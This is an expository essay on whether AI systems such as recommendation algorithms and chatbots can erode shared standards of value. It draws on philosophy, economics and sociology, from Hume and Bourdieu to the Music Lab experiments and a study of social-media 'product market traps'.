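# Whether AI systems can erode shared standards of value

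## What is a shared standard of "better", and what would it mean to lose one?

A shared standard of value is a way of judging better and worse that members of a group share and expect one another to use. Bakers have standards for bread, and scientists have them for evidence. People learn these standards from other people, such as teachers, rivals, critics and audiences. Much of that contact now passes through software. Recommendation algorithms choose which songs and posts people are shown, and chatbots draft and summarise what people write to one another. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have asked whether such systems can damage the standards themselves. Testing this requires distinguishing "values", "tastes" and "preferences", which people often use interchangeably, because good evidence that one has changed may be poor evidence that another has.

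### Preferences, choices and values

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a person's comparative evaluation of two things. "Ana prefers the waltz to the ballad" states a preference, but "Ana likes the waltz" does not, because it doesn't compare the waltz with anything. "The waltz is better than the ballad" makes a further claim, because it ranks the songs without attributing the ranking to anyone.

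A choice is an action that gives evidence of a preference, but it is not itself a preference. Economists often infer preferences from choices. If a shopper takes X when Y is on the same shelf, they infer that the shopper ranks X at least as high as Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed going further and defining preferences by choices alone. But the inference can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but would take it if the basket also held an orange. Her taste for apples is the same in both cases, but manners, a standard she shares with her host, let her act on it only when there is other fruit. Someone who had only a record of what Erna ate would find her inconsistent.

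Choices also depend on what people believe. An informed preference is one that a person would have with all the relevant facts, a calm mood and no errors of reasoning. It is hard to find out what anybody's informed preferences are, but the idea helps to separate changes in belief from changes in preference, which look alike from outside. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste and then stops believing that fluoride protects teeth may switch brands, though they want healthy teeth as much as ever. Someone who tires of a favourite mustard now wants something different. Only the mustard eater has had a preference change in the strict sense, meaning a change in what a person wants rather than in what they know or can choose.

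People have preferences about their own preferences, too. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Philosophers call this a second-order preference, and it lets people criticize their own wants.

The smoker's wish probably reflects a value, perhaps health or self-control. A value is something that a person or group considers worth caring about and uses to judge preferences, including their own. The European Social Survey (2023) treats values as standards or criteria, and distinguishes them from norms and attitudes by how broadly they apply. Honesty, for example, may matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude usually concerns one action, object or situation.

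The difference matters in practice to AI developers, who train chatbots partly on people's preferences between sample answers. Li (2026) points out in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that this practice tends to rest on the assumption that a system which matches human preferences also matches human values. In Li's hospital example, nurses may put holistic care and speaking up for the patient first, while physicians may put accurate diagnosis first, yet both professions answer to the same principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting a patient's autonomy. Pooling the two groups' preferences can hide how their priorities differ. It also doesn't directly reveal the principles that a nurse and a physician would appeal to if they disagreed about a case.

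### What makes a standard shared

The sociologist Howard Becker (1974), in *Art as Collective Action*, described dance musicians who can play together all night without having met before. Somebody names a title and a key and counts off four beats. The others know the melody, the harmony and perhaps the customary background figures from the title, and the audience knows the conventions well enough to respond.

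In an imaginary town where bands like this play every Saturday, musicians and listeners judge a song good if people can dance to it, if the words are worth hearing, and if a band can do something new with the tune. They constantly argue about particular songs, and they can argue rather than just say what they like because they judge songs by the same criteria.

Suppose that nearly everyone in the town also happens to arrive at the hall around eight. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained social rules by contrasting them with habits like this one. According to Shapiro's account of Hart in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, both are regular patterns of behaviour, but people criticise those who break a rule and regard the criticism as legitimate. They also treat the rule as a common standard, while people with a habit need not even notice that they have it. Shapiro suggests that an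 observer could recognise legitimacy by the fact that nobody criticises the critics for criticising. If a listener tells a singer that the words were lazy and the bystanders nod, the town has a standard about words, but it may not have one if they tell the listener to mind their own business.

People may accept a standard in Hart's sense without believing in it deeply, out of tradition, self-interest or the wish to do as others do. A drummer who privately loves ten-minute solos may play short ones to earn the fee, and criticise other drummers who play long ones.

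The town's standard works much like the rule that David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, thought people naturally look for when their tastes differ, one that would bring their sentiments into agreement or at least decide in favour of one over another. Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a cask of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume thought an acknowledged principle plays the part of the key in the arts. A bad critic can always fall back on "that is how I feel" unless an opponent can take examples the critic already admires, show that an acknowledged principle explains their effect, and then show that the same principle applies to the work in dispute. Hume added that some people's taste would still be better than other people's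 if nobody had ever stated a principle, though this would be harder to prove.

A shared standard depends on what people expect of one another. Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* that a social norm exists only if enough people believe it exists and expect enough others to follow it. She distinguishes norms, which often require people to act against their narrow interest, from conventions, which mostly help them coordinate, but she argues that both depend on expectations. A musical standard has something of each. It can therefore fail even if nobody's private taste changes. If each listener in the town still cares about the words but comes to think that nobody else does, listeners will stop complaining about lazy words, and bands will soon stop taking trouble over them.

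The shared standards that ensure good work can also prevent experiments. Becker describes a sculptor who took some designs to a shop of master lithographers. Large areas of solid colour were likely to show marks from the ink roller, so the sculptor proposed making the marks part of the design. The printers refused because other printers would see roller marks as poor craftsmanship.

### Five forms of erosion

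Replacement puts a different standard in place of the old one. Suppose the town's bands start posting recordings online, and players and listeners come to judge a song by whether its first five seconds stop people scrolling past. The town still has a shared standard, because people criticise a dull opening and others accept the criticism. But a waltz with a long introduction, which ranked high under the old standard, now ranks low.

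When a standard narrows, people keep using only part of it. They still judge a song by whether people dance to it, but no longer consider its words or inventiveness. Bands can no longer earn respect for those qualities, and the range of songs that anyone calls good shrinks.

With fragmentation, the town no longer has a shared standard. Each household hears different songs and judges them on different grounds, so a neighbor's criticism carries no weight. People may not notice this for a while because they still use the same words. Hume observed that everyone who speaks a language applauds "elegance" and blames "affectation", but that this agreement vanishes when critics discuss particular works. Li draws on a related distinction from philosophy between thin words such as "good", which praise without describing much, and thick words such as "cruel" or "honest", which describe and judge at once.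 People in a fragmented town could all go on saying "good" after they had stopped using words like "danceable" or "overwrought" in the same way, though they had once relied on those words to explain their judgments.

Freezing stops a standard from developing. Becker noted that conventions are seldom rigid and that artists can agree to do things differently. In the town, a band might play a dance tune far too slowly, annoy half the hall, win over a few couples, and find two years later that slow tunes count as good. Now suppose the hall books bands by their scores from a program built from the favourites of the past thirty years. The slow band gets no booking, so it has no chance to win anyone over. Some stiffness is normal, since conventions are tied to instruments, training and notation, and a small change in one often forces changes in the others, so anyone who claims that a standard has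 frozen has to show more than ordinary stiffness.

Loss of comparison is the most abstract of the five. Let A be the town's musical life before some change, and B its musical life afterwards. A is better by the old standard, and B is better by the new one. If people still share something with their earlier selves, such as the belief that a good Saturday gets the shy people dancing, they can use it to compare the two. If they share nothing of the kind, they have no basis for ranking them. Logicians would call the ranking incomplete, because neither A nor B is at least as good as the other. This differs from a tie, in which each is at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a ranking that further knowledge or reflection would fill from gaps that nothing would fill. Its example of the second kind is a person who cannot say whether the destruction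 of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Only the second kind amounts to a loss of comparison, since a town that has not yet thought about the matter may be able to rank A and B once it does.

A standard can change in most of these ways without getting worse. A town that once refused to take women seriously as bandleaders was right to replace that part of its standard. Calling a change erosion means claiming both that it took one of the five forms and that it did damage, and the claim of damage always needs an argument.

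Evidence for one form of erosion can also count against another, because narrowing makes people's judgments more alike and fragmentation makes them less alike. If researchers found that the town's listeners now choose more similar songs than they did ten years ago, that would fit narrowing and weaken the case for fragmentation among those listeners. Someone who took both growing similarity and growing division as proof of erosion, without saying where each should appear, would have a theory that no result could refute. Both can happen together, but at different levels. Listeners may grow more alike within each of two camps while the camps drift apart, or songs may converge while people's reasons for liking them diverge. Similarity of songs is also different from similarity of standards, since a town can agree closely on how to judge music and still produce very different kinds of music. So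 anyone claiming erosion has to specify the group, the period and what is being measured.

### How an algorithmic intermediary works

An algorithmic intermediary is a system that stands between people and what they see, make or choose, and that selects, ranks, writes or advises. Lazar's work of political philosophy *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) applies the term to social media, online shops, music services such as Spotify, search engines, chatbots and email. Lazar argues that these systems, unlike a plain telephone line, monitor the relations they carry and intervene in them in real time. Lazar limits the term to systems that convey communication or action between people, which excludes a model that helps a judge decide on bail. The definition used here is wider and includes such advice.

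Most such systems repeatedly make predictions and update them. When a listener in the town opens a music service, it uses records of what that listener and others have played, skipped and replayed to estimate how likely the listener is to play each available song to the end. It puts the likeliest songs at the top, records what the listener does, and adjusts its estimates. A chatbot writes answers rather than selecting existing items, and it is usually updated less often. Developers collect people's rankings of sample answers, adjust the model to produce more answers like those ranked high, and can use later reactions to adjust the next version. Within a single conversation, the model also fits each reply to what the user has just typed.

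The loop works on listeners' responses, such as plays, skips and ratings. Erna's apple shows how much a response can differ from a preference, and it differs even more from a standard. The service's selections also shape the record it uses to make its next predictions, because a listener cannot replay a waltz that never appeared on the screen.

Predicting people's tastes and learning from their reactions is not new. A record shop clerk does it too, but the clerk lives in the town, has opinions about which songs are good, and can be argued out of them. A service that ranks songs by how likely listeners are to finish them offers no opinions to argue with, and it can rank songs for thousands of towns at once. The contrast is less clear with chatbots, which give reasons and yield to objections.

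### Three claims to test

The worry about AI and shared standards bundles together three claims that need separate evidence.

The most modest claim is that AI systems change what people want. To show this from a change in what people click, researchers have to rule out the possibility that people want the same things but were shown different options or learned something new.

A bolder claim is that AI systems change the standards that people share. Lazar defends a version of this claim, arguing that social structures include widely held evaluative attitudes and consist partly of relations between people, so systems that reshape those relations will in time reshape the structures. Lazar adds that the results often differ from what the designers intended, and that causes are hard to assign because much of what people blame on "the algorithm" is done by other people acting through it. A change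 in what people want does not show whether their shared standards have changed. The town's listeners may come to crave a catchy opening and still agree that the waltz is the better song. Or their tastes may stay the same while their expectations of one another collapse.

The last claim is that such a change is a distinct kind of harm. Many of the harms an AI system might do to the town already have names, such as deception, manipulation, compulsive use and lost income for the bands. If one of these explains the damage in every case, then "erosion" is just a new name for familiar harms. The claim adds something only if the town could lose something valuable without any of these harms. That depends partly on whether anything makes a song good besides people valuing it.

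## Where do people's preferences come from?

Anyone who claims that AI systems change what people want needs some idea of how people come to want things. Economists, psychologists, sociologists and philosophers have given very different answers. Some economists doubt that tastes change at all, while some psychologists suspect that people mostly form their preferences when asked about them.

### Do tastes change?

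Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which don't change from year to year and are the same for everyone. They wanted economists to keep looking for differences in prices or incomes when behavior varies between people or over time, and never to settle for a difference in tastes as the explanation.

Stigler and Becker's main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the more of it they tend to want, which most people would call an acquired taste. Stigler and Becker suggested that listeners want music appreciation, which they have to produce themselves from time and skill. They wrote this as M = f(t, S), where M is the appreciation, t is the time spent listening, and S is "consumption capital", the ear for music that a listener has built up so far. Each hour of listening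 adds to S, so the next hour produces more appreciation. Because the same appreciation now takes less time, the listener seeks more of it, though they like it no more than they did at the start. Heroin has the opposite effect. Each dose reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more heroin, and the doses grow if the user won't settle for much less euphoria.

"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (Stigler and Becker, 1977) explains custom and advertising without assuming that people's tastes change. When the world changes permanently, old people change their habits less than young people do, because their skills suit the old world and they have fewer years left to benefit from new ones. Advertising gives consumers beliefs, true or false, about what a product will do for them. Someone who buys a heavily advertised necklace already wanted prestige and now believes that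 the necklace provides it.

Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove their thesis directly, and asked readers to judge it by how useful it was. It is also hard to disprove, since an economist can nearly always think of some skill or belief that would explain a change in behaviour. Their claim that people hardly differ in their tastes is easier to test. A field experiment that borrowed their framework and title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), found that people differed considerably on its measures of preference, which covered risk, competitiveness and confidence.

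Even so, the theory suggests that people could lose their skill at appreciating something without any change of taste. If a music service stopped playing waltzes in the imaginary town, listeners might slowly become less able to appreciate them and start skipping the few they heard. On this view, they could regain the skill with practice.

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argued the opposite, that markets and other economic institutions help to form people's wants. Institutions determine who meets whom, on what terms, to do which tasks and for what reward, and people pick up habits and values along the way. Bowles thought that most people acquire preferences much as they acquire an accent, by mixing with others and often without meaning to. The linguist William Labov had concluded from research in Philadelphia that people get their way of speaking from friends and rivals, not from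 teachers or radio announcers. In another study that Bowles cites, less than four hours of assigned tasks shifted people's attitudes on matters far removed from the tasks, such as the relation between the individual and society.

Bowles also set out a simple model of how a taste can survive even though another would serve people better. Suppose that everyone in the town prefers either waltzes or fast songs, and that newcomers pick up a taste partly because it benefits those who have it and partly because it is common. The shares of the two tastes stop changing when

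ασ(p − k) / (1 − α) = F − W

Here p is the share of people who prefer waltzes, and W and F are the benefits of preferring waltzes and fast songs. The pull of popularity has strength σ and is zero when p equals k, and α is the weight people give to popularity relative to benefit. If α and k are both one half, σ is 1, and 80% of the town prefers waltzes, the left side of the equation is 0.3. The share can then stay at 80% even though fast songs would bring people 0.3 more benefit. This balance is stable if the advantage of fast songs grows faster than the pull of popularity as waltzes spread. A chance rise in the number of waltz lovers then corrects itself. Institutions affect preferences in this model by changing its terms, such as who mixes with whom and whom people copy. A music service could do the same by putting popular songs at the top of the screen.

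Bowles conceded that little of the evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic. Some later experiments add to that evidence. Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, found that people cared less about others in more anonymous settings, and that market competition weakened their concern further. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011), in *Economic incentives and social preferences*, surveyed 50 experiments and found that payments meant to encourage generous behaviour commonly interfered with altruism and other social motives, though sometimes the two reinforced each other.

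Skill-based and taste-based explanations will often fit the same facts. But Bowles offered a test that helps with the simpler problem of telling a new preference from a response to new circumstances. By his test, a preference has changed only if the new preference also explains what people do in other settings. A listener who skips waltzes on a phone may do it because skipping takes one tap. If the same listener now also sits out the waltzes on Saturday night, the service has probably changed the listener's preferences as well as the circumstances.

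### Preferences that people construct when asked

Both sides of that dispute assume that people act on preferences they already have. Psychologists began to doubt this after experiments with gambling.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the safe bet was worth $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

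Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. Yet 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite mistake was rare, and 144 students never made it, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation. Low stakes can't be the whole explanation either. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino with players who staked their own money. When the bets favoured the player, people chose the safe bet 229 times and then priced the long shot higher in 185 of those cases (81%).

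Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price bets differently from how they choose between them. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually too little, so the $16 has the most influence on the price. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and give the odds more weight. If that is right, the effect should shrink when the prizes aren't money. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reports an experiment in which reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were non-monetary, such as a week of free films or a dinner for two.

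Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. The claim covers important, complicated or unfamiliar choices, such as jobs, houses and surgery, rather than simple tastes, such as whether somebody likes mustard. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but few people choose a career under those conditions. Slovic also quotes an argument he had made with two colleagues that designers of surveys on the value of clean air or wetlands should work like architects, helping people build a defensible view, rather than like archaeologists, because there may be no finished view to dig up.

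However, the evidence for constructed preferences is weaker than psychologists thought. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, by O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), points out that ordinary error can make people's choices differ from the prices they give. If everyone mildly prefers the safe bet, but pricing is harder than choosing, 90% might choose the safe bet and only 55% price it higher, even though nobody's preference has changed. The researchers compared 323 earlier experiments with what stable but noisy preferences could produce. Even on their strictest assumptions, they could statistically rule out stable preferences in only 20% of the experiments.

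They then turned to newer data that recorded choices and prices from the same people, and rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings. This stronger test assumes that both error and the differences between people follow a bell curve, so a rejection could instead mean that the assumption is wrong. Surprisingly, people looked more cautious when choosing in about half the groupings and when pricing in the other half. Preferences seem to shift with how researchers ask about them, but no one can yet predict the direction in general.

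People's stated preferences can depend on how they are asked, which makes it hard to show that an AI system has changed a preference. Researchers comparing preferences before and after people use a system need to ask the same question in the same way both times, and ideally repeat the comparison with other phrasings. The problem also affects how developers train chatbots, since people's rankings of sample answers may partly reflect how the developers asked for them.

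### Imitation, emulation and class

Sociologists have mostly traced people's wants to the influence of other people. Gabriel Tarde began his career as a magistrate. According to the introduction to *The Laws of Imitation* (1890), he noticed how much criminals copy one another and later concluded that everyone else does too. The encyclopedia entry *Tarde, Gabriel* describes his theory as an account of how beliefs and desires move between people through invention, imitation and opposition. For example, someone invents a dance, others copy it, and it eventually competes with an older dance that people also want to do. Tarde thought that people of lower standing tended to copy people of higher standing.

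In Hart's terms, though, copying alone produces a habit, not a standard. People who share a standard often hesitate and criticise together. Tarde, by contrast, even held that a person who hesitates before imitating is outside society for that moment, according to *General Sociology*.

Veblen, in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), explained how copying the rich can change what people find beautiful. His example compares a hand-wrought silver spoon worth ten or twenty dollars with a machine-made aluminium one that is worth ten or twenty cents and works at least as well. Owners of the silver spoon will say they paid for its beauty, so Veblen asked what would happen if it turned out to be a fake that only an expert could detect. He reckoned that the owner's pleasure in looking at it would fall by 80 or 90%, though it would look the same as before, and concluded that much of what the owner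 had enjoyed as beauty was the spoon's expense.

Veblen thought the spoon's owner was sincere. In his view, most people just want to live up to the accepted standard and avoid unkind remarks, and that standard rewards waste. They follow it even with underclothes and kitchen utensils, which no visitor will see. So a contest for status can shape people's sincere judgments. Veblen's percentages were guesses, though, and he did not survey owners.

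Pierre Bourdieu's *Distinction* (1979) draws on a survey of 1,217 people in Paris, Lille and a small provincial town, carried out in 1963 and 1967–68. The questionnaires asked about their tastes in furniture, food, singers, painters and music, and which subjects would make a beautiful photograph, such as a sunset over the sea, a car crash or cabbages. Manual workers tended to favour *The Blue Danube*, while university teachers and artists were much more likely to pick Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. Educated people were also more likely to think cabbages would make a beautiful photograph.

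Bourdieu explained the pattern by habitus, a set of lasting dispositions that people form in childhood from the conditions in which their families live. Families that have to spend carefully learn to ask what a thing is for, while families with money and schooling are free to attend to form and style. Children from the wealthier, more educated families arrive at school already familiar with what teachers admire. Teachers and employers mistake that familiarity for talent, so taste helps to pass class position from parents to children, even if nobody intends it.

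Later researchers found a more complicated picture. *Changing Highbrow Taste* (Richard Peterson and Roger Kern, 1996) compared American surveys from 1982 and 1992. It found that people who preferred classical music and opera also liked a wide range of popular genres, and that this range was wider in 1992 than in 1982. For *Money, Morals, and Manners* (1992), Michèle Lamont interviewed 160 upper-middle-class men in France and the United States, and found that the Americans in particular cared less about a person's culture than about their honesty or success. *Culture, Class, Distinction* (Tony Bennett, Mike Savage and colleagues, 2009) found that class still mattered in Britain, but so did age, gender and ethnicity. It also found a major divide between people who took part in many cultural activities and people who took part in few.

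These findings are evidence against a fixed hierarchy of tastes with Bach at the top. They are weaker evidence against the idea that taste marks status, since knowing about opera, country music and Senegalese jazz may now be a mark of status. Surveys of this kind can also show only that class and taste are correlated, not that class produced the tastes. But if Bourdieu was even partly right, some shared standards exclude people, and those people might have reason to welcome their erosion.

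### Wants that shrink to fit

In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the story and used it as a model of what he called adaptive preferences, which people adjust to match what they can get, without noticing that they do so. The fox changes a belief about the grapes, but preferences can change in the same way. A musician who can't get booked may, after a year, no longer want to perform. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker uses "adaptive preferences" more broadly, for the tendency to favour whatever one is used to.

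Elster distinguished adaptation from deliberately limiting one's wants, as Stoics and Buddhists do, and from learning through experience, as when people try both city and country life and find they prefer the country. To tell adaptation from learning, Elster suggested looking at what happens when the lost option returns. The musician whose love of the stage revives with the first booking had adapted, while someone who has learned from experience usually keeps the new preference. Elster was criticizing the utilitarian view that a society does well if it satisfies people's wants. If a society can do that by teaching people to want little, satisfied wants are a poor measure of how well it is doing.

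In a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Widows were generally worse off than widowers, and Amartya Sen took the widows' answers to show how little they had learned to expect. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who were badly undernourished and had no reliable clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about this until they learned about their situation from a government programme, and then they began to demand changes. Nussbaum therefore argued that a government should ask whether people are content and also check their lives against a list of things everyone ought to be able to do and be, such as being healthy and having a say in politics.

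Elster and Nussbaum would disagree about some cases. Elster looked for a fault in how a preference formed, so he could call a contented person's preference adaptive even if it was for something good. Nussbaum was more concerned with what the preference is for, so she needed a standard of a good life that does not depend on the preferences being judged.

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) objected to how readily development workers and philosophers call preferences adaptive. A woman who eats last and least may know that she is hungry. She may be giving up food to keep the goodwill of a family she can't afford to leave, which is a sensible choice among bad options. Calling her preference adaptive suggests that poverty has damaged her judgment, which invites outsiders to decide for her. Khader kept the concept but restricted it to preferences that conflict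 with basic flourishing, that people formed in bad conditions, and that they would probably give up in better ones. She also thought outsiders and the people who hold the preferences should work out together which ones qualify.

Critics of recommendation algorithms face both difficulties. Listeners in the town may say they are delighted with a service that plays them the same forty songs, but Sen's widows are a reason not to take this as proof that all is well. Yet a critic who says the algorithm has ruined their taste is doing what Khader warned against, and perhaps what Bourdieu's teachers did when they preferred Bach. Elster's test is more respectful, because the critic would give people back the missing songs and see what they do.

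### Why influence alone can't be the complaint

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on much of this research, including Tarde and Slovic, to argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want. They argue that developers who treat preferences as fixed targets will still change them, without paying attention. They propose governing how preferences develop over time. Whatever one thinks of that remedy, the premise is hard to dispute. Even Stigler and Becker, who held tastes constant, thought experience and advertising change nearly everything people do to satisfy them.

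Nobody's preferences have ever been free of outside influence, so critics of algorithms have no uninfluenced listeners to compare today's listeners with. An algorithm can make someone like a song, but so can an older sister, or a radio station whose owner takes money from record companies. It is therefore not enough to object that an algorithm shaped someone's taste.

Some ways of influencing people's preferences are better than others. Parents shape what their children want both by teaching them and by frightening them, and most people can tell the difference even if they disagree about borderline cases. A complaint about AI's influence needs to identify a fault in how it works, such as concealment, a loss of options, or the lack of any way to object. Philosophers have proposed several tests for such faults.

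The complaint also needs a fair comparison. A single listener can be compared with someone similar who gets their music some other way, but a comparison for a whole town is harder to find. If Bowles is right that tastes spread like accents, a listener who never uses the music service will still pick up some of its influence from neighbours who do.

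## How can everyone's choices add up to a standard that few would have chosen?

Tastes spread between neighbours partly because many things are worth more to a person when others choose them too. A telephone is useless to the only person who has one, and knowing a dance is not much use without partners. Economists call this a network effect. When it is strong, a group can settle on a practice that most members like less than the alternative, even though nobody's tastes have changed and nobody has chosen badly.

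### How early accidents decide

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), gives a well-known model of this. People who need a new technology arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two. Half naturally prefer one and half prefer the other, but both technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. Each person knows how good both technologies are at that moment, picks the one that is better for them, and keeps it.

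Suppose newcomers to the imaginary town each learn one dance, either the waltz or a fast dance. They get 10 points of enjoyment from learning their favourite or 5 from learning the other, plus 2 points for each person who already dances the one they choose. At first they all choose their favourite, because a lead of one or two dancers adds at most 4 points, which is less than the 5-point difference. A lead of three adds 6 points, so once either dance is three dancers ahead, every newcomer after that learns it.

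Suppose four of the first five newcomers prefer the fast dance. The sixth prefers the waltz but would get only 12 points from it (10 + 2), compared with 13 from the fast dance (5 + 8). So the sixth learns the fast dance, as does everyone who comes later.

If the two tastes are equally common, each dance starts with an even chance of winning. If the first newcomer prefers the fast dance, the fast dance's chance rises to two thirds. If the first two newcomers prefer it, that chance rises to five sixths. Even if 60% of newcomers prefer the waltz, the fast dance wins about 23% of the time.

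A dance is more likely to win if its fans feel strongly about it. Suppose the two tastes are again equally common, but waltz lovers now hold out until the fast dance is six ahead, while fans of the fast dance still give in when the waltz is three ahead. The waltz then wins with probability 6/(6 + 3), or two thirds.

Someone who knew everyone's tastes could predict that one dance would take over, but not which one. Arthur also pointed out that small incentives stop working once a group has settled on one option. A prize worth 2 points would have persuaded the sixth newcomer to learn the waltz. After ten more people had learned the fast dance, the prize would have to be worth more than 21 points.

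None of this happens if popularity makes a dance less attractive, perhaps because the floor gets crowded. Newcomers then tend to choose the less popular dance, both dances survive, and the early accidents stop mattering. Both can also survive if extra partners eventually stop making a dance more attractive. Real dancers can also learn both dances. So the model fits best where people have to pick one option and keep benefiting as more people pick the same one.

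Clocks are an example. Arthur mentions that the hands of some early clocks, including one made in 1433 for Florence cathedral, turned anticlockwise, and that this convention died out after about 1550. If a clockmaker revived it today, people would say the clock runs the wrong way. Clockwise motion began as one of two workable habits and is now a standard that people use to criticise clocks. Expectations help keep such a standard in place and can also help create it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, noted that expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely.

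### Eight histories of the same songs

Nobody can rerun history to see whether last year's hit song would be a hit again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round this by building a music website, the Music Lab, and running several histories at once. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of them young Americans. They could listen to any of 48 songs by almost unknown bands, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it free.

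The site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the others among eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw them in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top.

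In both runs, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds than in the independent group. It was also harder to predict which songs would succeed. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger when the site ranked the songs. The two runs drew different visitors (36% were female in the first and 74% in the second), but Salganik and colleagues doubted that this mattered much. A ranked list also puts popular songs where people look first, which probably matters a good deal when the typical visitor listens to only one song.

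Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The results show that people choose differently after seeing other people's choices. They don't show that popularity departs from merit as Hume understood it, because people who choose alone can have bad taste too. Nobody's taste had to change to produce these results, since a visitor with the patience for only one song might sensibly try one that others had downloaded.

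Within each world, however, visitors seemed to agree about the songs more than the independent listeners did. Someone who saw only one world could easily take this agreement for a shared judgment of merit, and then find reasons why the top song deserved its place. But people in another world agreed just as firmly on different songs.

*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 participants in which researchers inverted the popularity chart, so the download counts were false. Most of the songs that falsely appeared popular or unpopular became so over time. Whoever runs the chart can therefore deliberately influence which songs become popular, as chance did in the eight worlds.

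Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger outside the experiment, where advertising and critics also promote songs. But visitors to the experiment also couldn't talk to one another, and talking can correct people's tendency to copy each other as well as strengthen it. Somebody in the town, for example, could have said that the top song had lazy lyrics.

### Paying to be rid of an app you use

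Music Lab visitors lost nothing by ignoring the popular songs, but people who stay off a popular social media platform may lose a lot, because their friends make plans and share jokes there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this loss in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. The loss is an example of what economists call an externality, a side effect of some people's choices on others. Here, users' choice to be on the platform harms the people who aren't.

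Researchers usually measure what a free app is worth to someone by asking how much money they would need to give it up. The answer misleads if it includes the harm of being left out. Suppose that a student's wellbeing, counted in dollars, is 0 if nobody has the app, −10 if everyone has it, and −40 if everyone except her has it. She would want $30 to give it up alone, which makes the app look valuable, even though she would pay $10 for it not to exist.

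Bursztyn and colleagues call her situation a product market trap. In their notation, u(1, X) is her wellbeing if she uses the app while a share X of other people do, and u(0, X) is her wellbeing if she doesn't. She is in a trap if u(1, X) is greater than u(0, X) but less than u(0, 0). Economists had mostly assumed that u(0, X) is always zero, which rules out such traps.

In the summer of 2023, the researchers surveyed American college students about TikTok, Instagram and, for comparison, navigation apps such as Google Maps. The main sample had 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users and 272 users of the navigation apps. The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate the app for four weeks while everyone else kept it. A computer would then draw a random offer, and a student selected for the study would get it only if it was higher than the amount they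 had asked for. Students who exaggerated could not raise the offer, but they could miss one they would have accepted.

Next the researchers described a mass deactivation, which they would run if they could recruit two thirds of a university's students. They asked how much money a student would need to leave if all the other participants had also been asked to leave for money. Finally, they let students choose between keeping things as they were and deactivating everyone's accounts, including their own. The other students would get just enough money to make up for their loss, so nobody had to feel guilty about choosing for them.

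The averages below are for four weeks. A minus sign means that users would pay for the deactivation.

| | To leave alone | To leave when others have been asked to | For everyone to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $55 | $39 | −$24 |
| Instagram | $47 | $37 | −$6 |
| Maps | $49 | $41 | $17 |

About 90% of users wanted money to quit TikTok or Instagram if no one else did. But 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something for everyone to quit. Students who didn't use the platforms would pay even more, an average of $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, although the Instagram figure comes from only 25 students.

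The evidence of a trap is much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. The 235 Instagram users' answers averaged −$6, but they varied so much, from −$210 to $210, that this average can't be distinguished from zero. The median Instagram user wanted to be paid $10 for everyone to leave. Many Instagram users seem to be in a trap, but the average user may not be.

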